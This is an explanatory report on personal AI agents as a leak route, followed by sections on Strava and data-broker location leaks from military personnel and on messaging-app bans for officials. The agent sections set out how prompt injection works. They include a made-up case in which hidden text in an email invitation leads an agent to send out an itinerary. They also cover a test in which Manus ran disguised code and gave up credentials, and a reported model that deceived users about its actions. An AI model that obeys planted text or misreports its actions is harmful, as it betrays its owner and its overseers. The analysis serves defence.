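# AI agents on personal devices as a route for espionage and insider leaks

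## What a personal agent can reach, and how an outsider can redirect it

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, completes a task by choosing and carrying out actions such as sending mail, filling in a form or running a command. A personal agent is an AI agent that an individual sets up with access to their own accounts, files or devices. In the second half of 2026 several large companies began offering personal agents to the general public, which includes ministers' advisers, soldiers and the staff of defence contractors. Their phones hold a lot of information that a foreign intelligence service would want. An agent with access to such a phone can read much of that information and send it elsewhere, and an outsider can sometimes make it do so by putting the right words in something the agent reads.

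### From answering to acting

A chatbot can help its user word an email, but an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out what the user would probably want to say, and send the reply (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent works out what to do next, does it, checks the result and goes round again until it has finished. Suppose the owner types "move my dentist appointment to next week". A program wrapped around the model gives it that sentence and a list of tools it may use, such as the calendar and the mailbox. The model writes a request to see the calendar. The program runs the request under the owner's login and adds the result to the model's input text. The model then uses the longer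 text to request the next step, perhaps an email to the dentist. Anything the agent finds along the way is added to the same text as the owner's request, and this causes most of the problems described below.

Ordinary software also acts without supervision. A mail filter can forward every invoice to an accountant, for example, but it follows a rule that a person set beforehand. A stranger's message can trigger that rule but can't rewrite it. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agents, distinguishes them from other software by four traits: an agent keeps information from one interaction to the next, makes plans of several steps, uses outside tools, and can act without a human approving each step. Older chatbots have neither the tools nor the lasting memory, and conventional automation has no language model deciding what to do next.

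Lahjouji and Colaco note that as an agent becomes more autonomous, it touches more stores of data and the user can directly observe a smaller part of them. With a chatbot, a company could protect privacy at one point, the final answer, but an agent can leak data through a search query, a note to its own memory or a message sent halfway through the job, before anyone sees an answer.

### The agents on sale in late 2026

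Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and most of what it does is free. Two weeks later it led Apple's chart of free apps, ahead of ChatGPT, according to *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* (Revell, 2026). Within weeks of the launch, more than 3 million people a week were giving it at least one instruction, according to internal company figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The weekly figure is older but a better guide to actual use, because people can open an account in a minute and never use it.

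OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, at first only for paying customers. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch announcement, describes an agent that is always on, has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On 2 December the company extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, switched them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. This default matters to anyone worried about contractors, because an employee at a company with ChatGPT Enterprise can have an agent available without having chosen to install one.

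Google added agents to products that people already had. In August it let its voice assistant, Gemini Live, pass multi-step tasks to an agent called Spark, which is limited to subscribers on the Pro plan and above (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk*). In November it made a feature called Tasks free in six countries and tied it more closely to its office software (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Smaller companies had also released agents, including Instinct, Town and Manus. Enthusiasts run another agent, the free program OpenClaw, on their own computers and command it through WhatsApp or Telegram.

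None of the published counts separates out civil servants or soldiers. Muse's counts are in the millions, so some of them very likely use it, but how many do and what they have connected to it are unknown.

### What an owner hands over

Owners grant access one permission at a time, and it adds up. A personal agent may end up with:

- the mailbox, which is also a way into many other accounts, since password resets arrive there;
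- the calendar and the contacts, meaning where the owner will be and with whom, plus the numbers of people who never agreed to any of this;
- files, on the device or in online storage. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that files usually carry no access rules of their own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open;
- browser sessions. If the browser is already logged in to a travel site, the site treats the agent as the owner;
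- location and the microphone, where the owner grants them. A voice assistant needs the microphone at least while its owner is talking to it;
- the memory of past sessions, which may be the most revealing item of all, because it is a digest of the others.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a mass-market agent that can already open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate, pay, and keep working after its owner closes the app. Muse remembers what matters to its owner and can act on details the owner mentioned only once. Owners can choose how much access Muse has to each connected service, including whether it can send mail or only read it.

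People do not always grant narrow permissions, and a broad permission stays in force after the task is done. Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often hold wider permissions than any single task requires, so a misdirected agent can reach far more than its current request needs. If someone connects an agent to their mailbox to find one receipt, the agent can still read ten years of correspondence the next day.

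Muse and dots run on computers that Meta and OpenAI operate, and the owner uses the phone mainly to talk to the agents. Connecting data to either agent therefore gives its operator access to that data, even if nothing goes wrong. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, but the owner may set it to use a language model hosted elsewhere.

### Text that the agent takes for an order

Prompt injection is text placed in something an AI system reads, such as a mail, web page or document, that makes the system follow the author of the text and not its user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in 2022. It works like this:

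1. An outsider writes a passage addressed to the agent and puts it where the agent will come across it. An email is enough, since anyone can send one.
2. The owner asks for something unremarkable, such as a summary of the morning's mail.
3. The program around the model fetches the mail and adds it to the text that already contains the owner's request.
4. The model continues from that combined text. Sometimes it treats the outsider's passage as the next thing to do.
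5. The program carries out the step under the owner's login.

The outsider never touches the device or learns a password. This attack is called prompt injection, and its victim is the user. Willison distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to do something its maker forbids, such as giving out a dangerous recipe. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor.

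*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a language model can't simply ignore instructions from strangers. It compares the problem with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers have largely fixed that weakness because a database treats commands and stored data differently, so they can send a visitor's entry through a channel whose contents the database will never execute. A language model has no such channel. It receives one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models work in, and predicts the next. In the paper's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line as the same kind of material.

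Developers have partial remedies. They train models to rank the user's instructions above anything found in a document, mark outside text as such, and scan for known tricks. David C thinks these measures make attacks harder, but says they are added to a technology that does not itself distinguish the user's instructions from outside text. He considers it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. Blocking known phrases is the weakest remedy, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Willison is harsher about the products that vendors sell as guardrails. They tend to advertise catching 95 per cent of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. At that rate, a sender who can try a hundred variants for free would expect about five to get through. David C notes that an attacker who needs many tries also leaves failed attempts in the logs,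 which helps defenders if they read them.

Both men wrote in 2025, and models have become more resistant since, but a test from October 2026 suggests that this resistance has limits. The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026) describes how Salt Labs, the research team of an American security company, emailed an attack to a Gmail account that it had connected to Manus. Manus refused a plain instruction to run some code. The researchers then disguised the code and presented decoding it as part of reading the message. Manus decoded the code and ran it, which gave the researchers the credentials for the account's Gmail and Google Drive. The test covered one product and one account, so it gives no success rate, but it shows that an agent able to recognise the crude form of an attack still fell for a reworded one, as David C's argument would lead one to expect.

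Security engineers have long called a program in this position a "confused deputy", meaning a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. An archive clerk with a master key might similarly fetch a file for a visitor carrying the right letterhead. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot reliably make that check. He advises designers to assume that the confusion will happen, to limit the damage it can do, and to plan for a worst case in which the attacker controls the agent's tools directly.

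### The three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the danger to a combination that a layman can check. An agent is open to theft by prompt injection when it has all three of these:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send data out.

If any one of them is missing, a planted instruction may still do damage, such as deleting files, but it cannot make the agent send the owner's secrets to the attacker. The last condition covers more than sending mail. An agent can also pass information to an outsider by requesting a web address, loading an image from a server the outsider controls, or showing its owner a link to click. Security people call this exfiltration, which means moving data out of a device or network without permission.

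Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers had found the flaw by mid-2025. He says the vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, usually by blocking the route data could leave by rather than by training the models to ignore strangers' instructions. These fixes suit a product whose maker controls every route out, but they help much less when owners combine tools from different suppliers, because nobody has checked the combination.

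A personal agent meets the conditions almost by definition, and access to a mailbox is enough. The mailbox holds private data, strangers can write to it at any time, and an agent that may answer mail can send data out. Meta's design for Muse focuses mostly on controlling what the agent sends. A second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks its owner before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Muse can also use stored passwords without seeing them. These precautions are sensible, and they mostly restrict outbound data, which is where Willison says fixes have worked. But if the Sentinel is a language model reading text that an outsider has influenced, it is partly vulnerable to the same manipulation it is meant to catch. Owners may also approve a harmful request if they don't check it carefully.

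### An invitation to a conference

An invented case shows where each condition matters. An adviser in a trade ministry has a personal agent on her own phone that can read and send her private mail and see her calendar. She has copied her official trips into that calendar to keep her schedule in one place.

1. An invitation arrives from what looks like a policy conference. Beneath the visible programme is a passage in lettering that does not show on the screen. It is written for the agent, and presents the delegate's travel details as something the organisers need with the reply.
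2. That evening the adviser asks her agent to deal with the day's invitations, and it opens this one. Here the *untrusted content* comes in. Had the agent handled only messages from people she already knew, leaving strangers' mail for her to read herself, the passage would never have reached the model.
3. The model takes the hidden passage as part of the task. It searches the calendar and finds next week's flights, the hotel, and the names of two colleagues who are travelling with her to a negotiation. This step needs the *private data*. Had the calendar connection shown only which hours were free, the search would have turned up nothing worth having.
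4. The agent writes a courteous reply, includes the itinerary and sends it. This is the *way out*. Had the agent been able to draft mail but not send it, or load anything from the web, the itinerary would have stayed on the phone.
5. The adviser sees a note that her agent has answered the invitation. That is true.

There is no malware for a virus scanner to find. The sent folder contains one polite message from her own account to an address that had written to her first.

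Removing any of the three conditions would have taken away something she wanted, which is why people leave them in place. An agent that cannot read strangers' mail cannot sort invitations, and one that sees only her free hours cannot plan a trip around them. Asking her to approve each message seems the least disruptive change, but it is also the least reliable. She has just told the agent to answer invitations, so she expects requests to approve those answers. For the check to work, she would have to open every draft and read it to the end.

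David C passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A conference organiser has no right to look in the adviser's calendar, so an agent reading the organiser's mail should not have that right either until it has finished with the mail and put it away. The rule would have stopped the theft at the third step without anyone having to be vigilant. It would also make the assistant clumsier, since comparing an invitation with the calendar is most of its job.

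### Who the insider is

Security services classify this sort of loss as insider threat, which is harm done, deliberately or not, by someone or something with authorised access. A malicious insider copies documents for money or out of a grudge. A careless insider means no harm but breaks a rule to save time, for example by emailing a draft to a private account to finish at home. A deceived insider does what an outsider wants while believing the request is proper, like a clerk who pays a forged invoice. Employers use vetting and monitoring to watch for malicious insiders, and rely more on training and clear rules for careless ones. The usual defence against deception is a second check through another channel, such as phoning the supplier before paying.

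The ministry in the example has two insiders to think about: the adviser and her agent, which the "or something" in the definition covers. The adviser carelessly copied official trips into a calendar that an unapproved program could read. The agent had authorised access, at least from her, and was deceived into using it for a stranger. Training can teach a clerk who has been fooled once to be suspicious of invoices in general, but the Manus test gives reason to doubt that an agent that refuses one form of a trick is protected against the next.

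### Four routes to a leak

The foreign service could have obtained the same itinerary by another route, and a ministry that misidentifies the route will fix the wrong weakness.

The simplest way for information to leak is for the user to share too much with the agent. No attacker is involved at this stage. Muse asks users to link their mail and calendar when they first open the app, The Korea Daily reports, and the agent becomes more useful with every account they add. An official who links a work calendar may be giving the agent information they have no authority to share. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has told OpenClaw users to keep sensitive data away from the agent and to grant only the permissions a task needs.

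The vendor, or a government with power over the vendor, can also take the data from where it is stored. Meta says that it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, and that people can opt out of having their interactions used for training. It has also promised a version, due later in 2026, that encrypts everything with a key only the owner holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can access the data in the ordinary version. A court or a security service may be able to make a company hand over data it can read, however careful the owner is with suspicious emails.

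An outsider can also redirect the agent, as in the adviser's case. This attacker doesn't need influence over the vendor or any help from the owner beyond the permissions already granted.

Finally, the agent may overstep even when nobody has attacked it. Vendors now advertise agents that act on their own initiative. OpenAI, for example, says dots find ways to help before the user asks. Such an agent could attach the wrong file or copy in a person who should not see the thread, because that looked like the way to finish the job. If the agent also misreported its actions, an official could ask it what it had sent, and to whom, and get a false answer. OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026),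 a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. The company caught the fault in testing and gave dots an earlier model that it considers much better aligned.

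## Fitness and location apps: from the 2018 Strava map to a French aircraft carrier in 2026

Phones leaked military secrets for years before anyone could install a personal agent on one, often because their owners recorded a run and let an app publish the route. The Pentagon wrote a rule against this in 2018, so fitness apps offer an unusually long record of what happens when an employer tells soldiers and officials how to use their own devices.

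### A map with no names on it

Strava is a fitness app and social network where runners and cyclists record their routes by GPS and share them. In 2017 the company published a Global Heat Map, which combined its users' routes on one world map and showed a path more brightly the more people had travelled it. The map covered activity from 2015 to September 2017 (Baldor, 2018, *Pentagon restricts use of fitness trackers, other location-sharing apps*, Associated Press).

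On Strava's map, big cities were bright, while Iraq and Syria were mostly dark with a few small bright patches. In January 2018, people began to ask who was jogging there. Nathan Ruser, then a 20-year-old student, was one of several independent analysts who used the map to identify American outposts in both countries, CIA compounds in Somalia, British bases in the Falklands and Italian ones in Djibouti, according to *Running Into Open Secrets*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The map also exposed an American base in Niger that the public had not known about. At some sites it showed the layout, because troops had run laps around the perimeter, as Slayton (2026) recalls in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*.

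The people most likely to attack some of these places already knew where they were, so the routes outside the fence were probably more useful to them. The map seemed to show the routes troops took when they left a base, which would help someone plan an ambush or a bombing, according to Shephard Media's *Exercise tracking map highlights deployed troops’ location*.

An analyst could have learned very little from a single anonymous track in the Syrian desert, since it could have come from an aid worker, a faulty receiver or a soldier passing through. Hundreds of tracks around the same loop rule out those explanations. The loop shows roughly where the fence is, and the brighter lines inside it show which roads people use. The dark area around the loop suggests that hardly anyone living there uses Strava, so whoever does is probably a foreigner. In Paris, pooling the tracks would hide a soldier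 among thousands of other joggers.

Combining items that look harmless separately can reveal something secret, an effect called aggregation. Officials also worry about it with unclassified documents. The heat map surprised people because pooling data and removing names is a standard way to protect privacy. This protects individual runners fairly well, but it can still show where the barracks are, and someone aiming a mortar can use that without knowing any runner's name.

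### What the Pentagon banned in August 2018

On 6 August 2018 the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, banned defence personnel, with immediate effect, from using "geolocation features and functionality" in "locations designated as operational areas" (Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Garamone, 2018, *New DoD Policy Prohibits GPS-Enabled Devices in Deployed Settings*).

Shanahan banned the use of location functions, so a soldier could keep a smartwatch as long as its location function was off. The ban covered fitness trackers, phones, tablets and smartwatches, whether government-issued or personal, and the apps and services running on them.

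"Operational areas" meant anywhere that personnel were deployed, and commanders could decide where else the ban should apply. In Baldor's examples, troops in Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan and parts of Africa would have to switch the function off, while those at Fort Hood in Texas or the naval station at Norfolk could probably keep using it.

Commanders could also make exceptions for government phones, allowing location services if they were necessary for the mission, after weighing the risk. The rule for personal phones was stricter: commanders first had to carry out a "threat-based comprehensive operations security survey", according to *New policy prohibits DoD employees from using GPS services in operational areas* (2018), a notice from DLA, the Pentagon's supply agency.

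This was a good rule because soldiers could easily understand it and obey it by changing a setting, at no cost to the taxpayer. Since Shanahan had named a function rather than a particular company, it also applied to future apps. Its weakness was that a commander can't tell whether the location setting is off on a private phone in someone's pocket.

### Presidents' bodyguards

Strava users who leave their profiles public can expose themselves even without a heat map. In 2024 two reporters for Le Monde, Sébastien Bourdon and Antoine Schirer, looked for people who had logged runs near Emmanuel Macron's weekend house outside Paris. They compared those people's other workouts with Macron's foreign trips, then checked photographs to see who stood next to him. Once they had identified a bodyguard, they could predict where Macron would stay on his travels. Some of the guards were easier to identify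 because they used their real names on Strava, and their LinkedIn pages confirmed their employer.

The pair then identified 26 members of Joe Biden's Secret Service detail, some of whom had posted pictures of their families. They found several of Vladimir Putin's guards through runs at the Black Sea palace that he denies having built. Their attempts to identify other leaders' guards failed for reasons that had little to do with security. For example, people in China do not use Strava, and the German chancellor has no isolated holiday home where a guard's run would stand out.

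Strava replied that location sharing is opt-in and that it expects people in sensitive jobs to use its privacy controls. Bourdon largely agreed in an interview with GIJN, calling the settings "quite good" and saying that most of the people he was looking for had not used them. But *Fitness App Reveals Location of French Carrier Strike Group* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that new Strava profiles are public until the user changes them. Plenty of people never open the settings menu, and a bodyguard who doesn't is therefore visible.

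### Seven kilometres around a deck

In March 2026 Le Monde used Strava to locate the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle. The United States had gone to war with Iran on 28 February, and on 3 March Macron announced that the carrier would move to the eastern Mediterranean. According to Gizmodo's *Strava’s Fitness App Exposed the Real-Time Location of a French Aircraft Carrier*, on the morning of 13 March a young officer, whom Le Monde called "Arthur", ran seven kilometres in 35 minutes around the deck of either the carrier or one of its escorts. He logged the run on his public Strava profile.

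The sailor's Strava track put him northwest of Cyprus, about 100 kilometres from the Turkish coast. Le Monde checked the position against satellite imagery, found the ships, and published on 19 March. A military spokesperson responded that using Strava this way "does not comply with the current guidelines" and that sailors are "regularly made aware" of them, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *French sailor goes running, reveals flagship’s location via fitness app* (2026). The navy added that it would take "appropriate measures" if the report was true.

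Arthur gave away less than it might seem. The president had already announced the deployment. On the day of the run, the group's commander, Rear Admiral Thibault Haudos de Possesse, described its strength at the defence ministry in Paris: twenty Rafale fighters on the carrier, three French frigates, a supply ship, and a frigate each from Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. Aircraft carriers are also not very hard to track.

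The admiral had withheld the ship's position, and Arthur's run revealed it almost in real time. An enemy with a satellite would have known where to point it. A ship making 20 knots can be nearly 900 kilometres away a day later, so the coordinates were of little use by the time Le Monde published, six days after the run. But Arthur uploaded his runs daily, so somebody following his profile could have had a new position each morning.

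### Other countries, other apps

Arthur was one of many service members exposed through Strava in 2026. The i Paper used the app to identify 519 British military personnel, some of them at Northwood, the armed forces' command headquarters. A senior source there called the data "damn good intelligence for the enemy" (the5krunner's *Strava Exposes 519 UK Military Personnel at Nuclear Bases* (2026) summarises the investigation). In August, Sky News counted more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites in the area of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. According to Slayton, Iran later attacked many of those sites.

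Privacy settings would not have prevented every such leak. In September a French security specialist reportedly found that the servers of Polarsteps, a travel app, gave out far more data than the app displayed, so users could not have noticed the leak from what they saw on screen. The leak made more than 30 service members traceable, according to The Brussels Times' *Sensitive data on Belgian military personnel exposed for months* (2026).

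### Location data for sale

Phones also feed a trade in location data that, unlike a publicly posted run, their owners hardly ever see. Apps with permission to read a phone's location pass it to advertising companies, and data brokers collect the records and sell them on, sometimes through a chain of middlemen. Apple and Google give each phone an advertising ID, a number that lets a broker join points from many apps into a single trail. The trail has no name attached, but if a phone is usually at one address at night and inside an air base during the day, identifying its owner should not take long.

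The Pentagon has known for a decade that phone location data can reveal troop movements. In 2016 a contractor showed commanders of American special forces that he had followed phones from their home bases in the United States to a disused cement factory in Syria, where American and allied troops were reportedly assembling for operations. Wyden (2026), a letter from Senator Ron Wyden and 13 other members of Congress to the Pentagon's chief information officer, recounts the episode.

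Journalists from Wired, Bayerischer Rundfunk and Netzpolitik.org repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2024. An American broker gave them a free sample of its data, with more than 3 billion location points from 11 million devices. In it they found 12,313 devices that seemed to have spent time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany. Sherman (2024), in *Tackling Data Brokerage Threats to American National Security*, quotes their figures for three of the sites:

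| Site | Location signals | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Büchel, where the US reportedly stores up to 15 nuclear weapons | 38,474 | up to 189 |
| Grafenwöhr, a training area for thousands of US troops | 191,415 | up to 1,257 |
| Ramstein, an air base that supports US drone operations | 164,223 | nearly 2,000 |

At Büchel, the data averaged about 200 signals per device, enough to follow people around the base. The journalists could identify the main entrances and the busiest spots, and they traced people home. They followed four phones from Ramstein to brothels, information a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail. They followed other phones to the base's schools.

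Aggregated data poses a risk here, much as it did with the heat map. Sherman, a researcher who studies data brokers, points out that an attacker can learn when a building is emptiest from an hourly count of phones, without identifying anyone. He concludes that laws protecting only "personally identifiable" data would not address this danger.

Later reporting found that a Lithuanian company had sold the data to the American broker before the journalists got their sample, according to *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

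### Why the 2018 order barely touches the brokers

Shanahan's order technically covers this trade, because it forbids location features in any app used in an operational area, but it does far more against Strava than against brokers. A soldier who has just posted a run knows which app to change, but he doesn't know whether his weather app or a game is selling his position, so he would have to turn off location for the whole phone. Even that may not work. In written answers to Wyden, CENTCOM (2026) said it warns personnel in its guidance that turning location off does not always fully disable it on commercial products.

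The order also applies only in the operational area. Germany is not a war zone, so an airman at Ramstein could leave location tracking on without breaking any rule, unless the local commander had extended the ban. The order never applied to his children. Sherman calls the 2018 policy "necessary but wholly insufficient", because taking off a Fitbit does not stop a broker from buying data from the apps on an officer's phone.

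Governments could regulate the sellers instead. A US law bans some sales to some foreign countries, but Sherman expects buyers to evade it through front companies elsewhere. The Pentagon also has mixed motives, because it buys location data itself. In 2022 its Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it searches such data on people inside the United States without a warrant.

The National Security Agency recommends a more modest remedy, switching off the advertising ID. CENTCOM told Wyden in April 2026 that it had turned off personalised advertising on government phones, but that users could still change a related setting for ad targeting. The Army says it has disabled the ID by default on its phones since at least February 2026. The Air Force waited ten years to act. It began on 23 July and finished on 27 July, according to a memo attached to Wyden and Harrigan (2026), a letter asking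 the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

In *Exclusive-US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (Satter, 2026), privacy specialist Zach Edwards says that turning off ad trackers should keep the phones out of many bulk sales of location data, though someone determined to track a phone could still combine its technical details with network data. The larger gap is that the military services made the change only on devices they manage. Wyden and Harrigan raise the possibility that all the military location data now on sale comes from personal phones.

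Phones can also be tracked without an app. Mobile networks use a system called SS7 to share a phone's location so that it can make and receive calls abroad, and people with access to the system can look that location up. Gary Miller of Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital spying, told the Financial Times that he would be very surprised if Iran were not using SS7 to track American phones in the region. Soldiers can't turn this tracking off in their phone settings, so carriers would have to block it. In October 2026, Pentagon auditors found that officials had failed to check whether carriers were adequately protecting such data (Latchem and Neal, 2026, *Hegseth Accused of Exposing Troops to Enemy Spies*).

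### Has anyone died because of it?

The most commonly cited case is that of Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander accused of a missile attack that killed 23 civilians in Ukraine. In 2023 someone shot him dead while he was running in Krasnodar, near the end of a route he often took. He regularly logged his runs on Strava, and the killer is suspected of using the app to find him, but this is unproven. Hours after the murder Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's military intelligence, "liked" Rzhitsky's latest run on the app, but he denied that his department was involved. The like shows only that Budanov could see the profile after the killing. Someone could also have learned Rzhitsky's routine by watching the street for a couple of weeks.

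There is similar evidence from the Iran war. Troops at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan regularly posted runs on Strava. The posts paused in March 2026 and resumed in April, concentrated around the barracks. In July Iran attacked the base's housing and killed three soldiers. This sequence doesn't show that Iran used the posts, because Iran had other ways to find the barracks. It reportedly received Russian intelligence, including satellite imagery. *Online Maps Reveal Sensitive Information on U.S. Military Bases* (Crowe, 2026) also reports the investigative group Bellingcat's finding that Google Maps and similar services label accommodation, gyms and fuel points on American bases in the region.

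On broker data, CENTCOM told Wyden that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting commercial location data "to target or surveil" its personnel. It gave no details and named no country. Sherman (2026), in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, thinks Iran is the most likely, but he infers this from who was fighting. The phrase "target or surveil" would be accurate even if adversaries had only watched personnel and never used the data in an attack. According to L'Orient Today, no specific case directly links an Iranian attack on American troops to phone tracking, and a US official denied that tracking had played a major role.

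It is reasonable to believe that foreign intelligence services use this data, since it is cheap and useful. Nobody has publicly shown that it caused a particular death.

### What eight years of rules achieved

The American order was clear and easy to carry out, and the French navy regularly reminded its sailors of its guidelines. Yet in 2026 military personnel were leaking their positions through Strava, the app that had embarrassed the Pentagon in 2018. These leaks do not necessarily mean that the rules failed.

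Reporters can find the runs that people posted but not those that thousands of others kept private, so news stories don't measure how many people followed the order. Sky News's 1,300 users would indicate poor compliance if they were half of everyone who exercised at those sites, but good compliance if they were two per cent. Nobody has published the total, or a comparable count from before the order.

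One possible sign that the rules worked is the gap in the posts from Muwaffaq Salti. CENTCOM imposed its strictest location controls across the region on 28 February, and the posted runs stopped in March. The troops may have obeyed for a month and then gradually returned to their old habits. But a war had also just begun, and they may have stopped jogging because Iran was firing missiles.

Partial obedience does more to hide a base than a ship. A heat map needs many tracks, so if nine soldiers in ten switch off, the outline of a base grows fainter and may disappear. A single public run can reveal a ship's position, so even a very well-trained crew can give it away. If each of 2,000 people aboard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting a public run during the voyage, the chance that at least one does so is about 86 per cent.

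For that sort of secret, a setting that an administrator controls works better than another reminder. The Air Force changed the configuration of its phones, so it did not have to persuade its personnel one by one to give up their advertising IDs. It cannot do that to a phone that an airman bought himself, and CENTCOM still allowed personal smartphones in the theatre when it answered Wyden in April 2026.

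By July commanders were considering making some troops in the Middle East hand in their phones altogether, according to *US military may require some troops in Mideast to surrender cell phones* (Stewart, 2026). The immediate worry was videos, which the regional commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said were helping Iran to judge its strikes and pick targets. Taking phones away would also stop the leaks from recorded runs and data brokers. But many soldiers would lose their easiest way of talking to their families, which the Pentagon had avoided in 2018 by banning only geolocation functions.

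## Messaging apps: bans, approved lists and officials who use their own phones

Most employers can't collect their staff's phones, but they can decide which apps people may use for work. They have argued about messaging apps for years, because officials now type into chats what they once would have said in a corridor. Those arguments are also relevant to personal agents. An agent with access to its owner's chats reads them after the phone has decrypted them, so the app's encryption doesn't keep out the agent or anyone who has redirected it.

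### The House bans WhatsApp

In June 2025 the chief administrative officer of the US House of Representatives, Catherine Szpindor, banned WhatsApp from the House's devices. Her office told staff in an email, which Axios obtained, that WhatsApp was not open enough about how it protects users' data, did not encrypt stored data, and posed "potential security risks", which the email did not describe.

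From 30 June, staff could not keep the phone, desktop or browser version of WhatsApp on any House device. The ban applied to managed devices, which are phones and computers whose software and settings the employer controls. The email suggested Microsoft Teams, Wickr, Signal, iMessage and FaceTime as alternatives. Szpindor's office had already restricted some AI products, including Copilot and DeepSeek.

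Meta, which owns WhatsApp, disagreed "in the strongest possible terms". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end by default, so not even WhatsApp can see them, and that most apps on the House's approved list do not offer this protection. Meta also pointed out that the Senate had assessed WhatsApp and allowed it, according to CyberScoop's *Meta confused over WhatsApp ban issued to House staffers*.

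### What the encryption covers

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. WhatsApp's servers relay the message but cannot read it, and neither can someone tapping the network. But each phone has to display the message in readable form, so anyone holding the phone while it is unlocked can read it, as can spyware running on the phone. In November 2025 the US cyber agency CISA warned about spyware aimed at messaging apps, according to a CyberScoop report on a later campaign.

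Meta and the House were partly addressing different issues, since Meta described messages travelling between phones and the House complained about stored data. Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, suggested that the House might mean backups, and called their lack of encryption "a real issue with WhatsApp". The app can encrypt a backup end to end, but only if the user turns on the option in the settings and creates a password. An official who never did so could have sent every message encrypted and still left a less protected copy of the whole conversation in an online backup.

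Meta's comparison with the approved apps is weaker than it sounds, because four of the five alternatives in the email (Signal, iMessage, FaceTime and Wickr) also encrypt end to end. Only Teams fits Stone's description, though he may be right about the full list, which is on an internal House page.

The complaint about transparency is harder to judge, because Szpindor's office declined to elaborate. Green and his colleague Thomas Rid wondered whether the real worry was the AI features Meta had built into WhatsApp. But Rid said that, as he understood it, Meta and the House had not discussed those features.

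The House's concern about stored data was reasonable, and its ban was easy to obey because staff had other apps. But the ban may have moved some conversations rather than ended them. It covered House devices, and the notice did not mention the lawmakers themselves. Stone said that members and their staffs regularly use WhatsApp. A staffer whose contacts all use it can continue on a private phone, where the House can neither remove the app nor check the backup settings. The ban does keep WhatsApp from reaching the contacts and files on House phones.

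### Nineteen people in a Signal chat

Three months before the House recommended Signal, senior US officials had leaked an attack plan on it. President Trump's national security adviser had set up a Signal group to discuss strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. Its 19 members included the vice-president, the secretaries of state and defence, the director of the CIA and, by mistake, the editor-in-chief of The Atlantic.

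The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, later reconstructed what the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had done. All times are in Washington:

- At 8.54 pm on 14 March, the head of CENTCOM emailed the strike plan to Hegseth's office over a classified network. The email was marked SECRET and closed to foreign nationals.
- At 11.44 am on 15 March, Hegseth posted launch times, strike times and types of aircraft to the Signal group from his personal phone.
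- At about 1.45 pm, the strikes began.

His message included the assurance that "We are currently clean on OPSEC", meaning operational security. The same sentence was in the classified email.

Hegseth declined to be interviewed and would not hand over the phone. The Pentagon supplied only some of the messages because a member of the group had set them to auto-delete, so the investigators had to rely partly on the transcript The Atlantic had published.

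The inspector general did not conclude that Hegseth had leaked classified information. A defence secretary can declassify his department's secrets, and Hegseth wrote that he had used his discretion to make an "unclassified summary". The inspector general accepted that he had this authority, but found that he had broken Pentagon instruction 8170.01, which forbids staff to do official business on a personal device or to send nonpublic information through an unapproved app. The instruction also protects controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified US government information that may not be released without review. Staff may not use a commercial app for any of this, however secure it appears. Hegseth and his office also broke the law on records by not forwarding the messages to an official account within 20 days.

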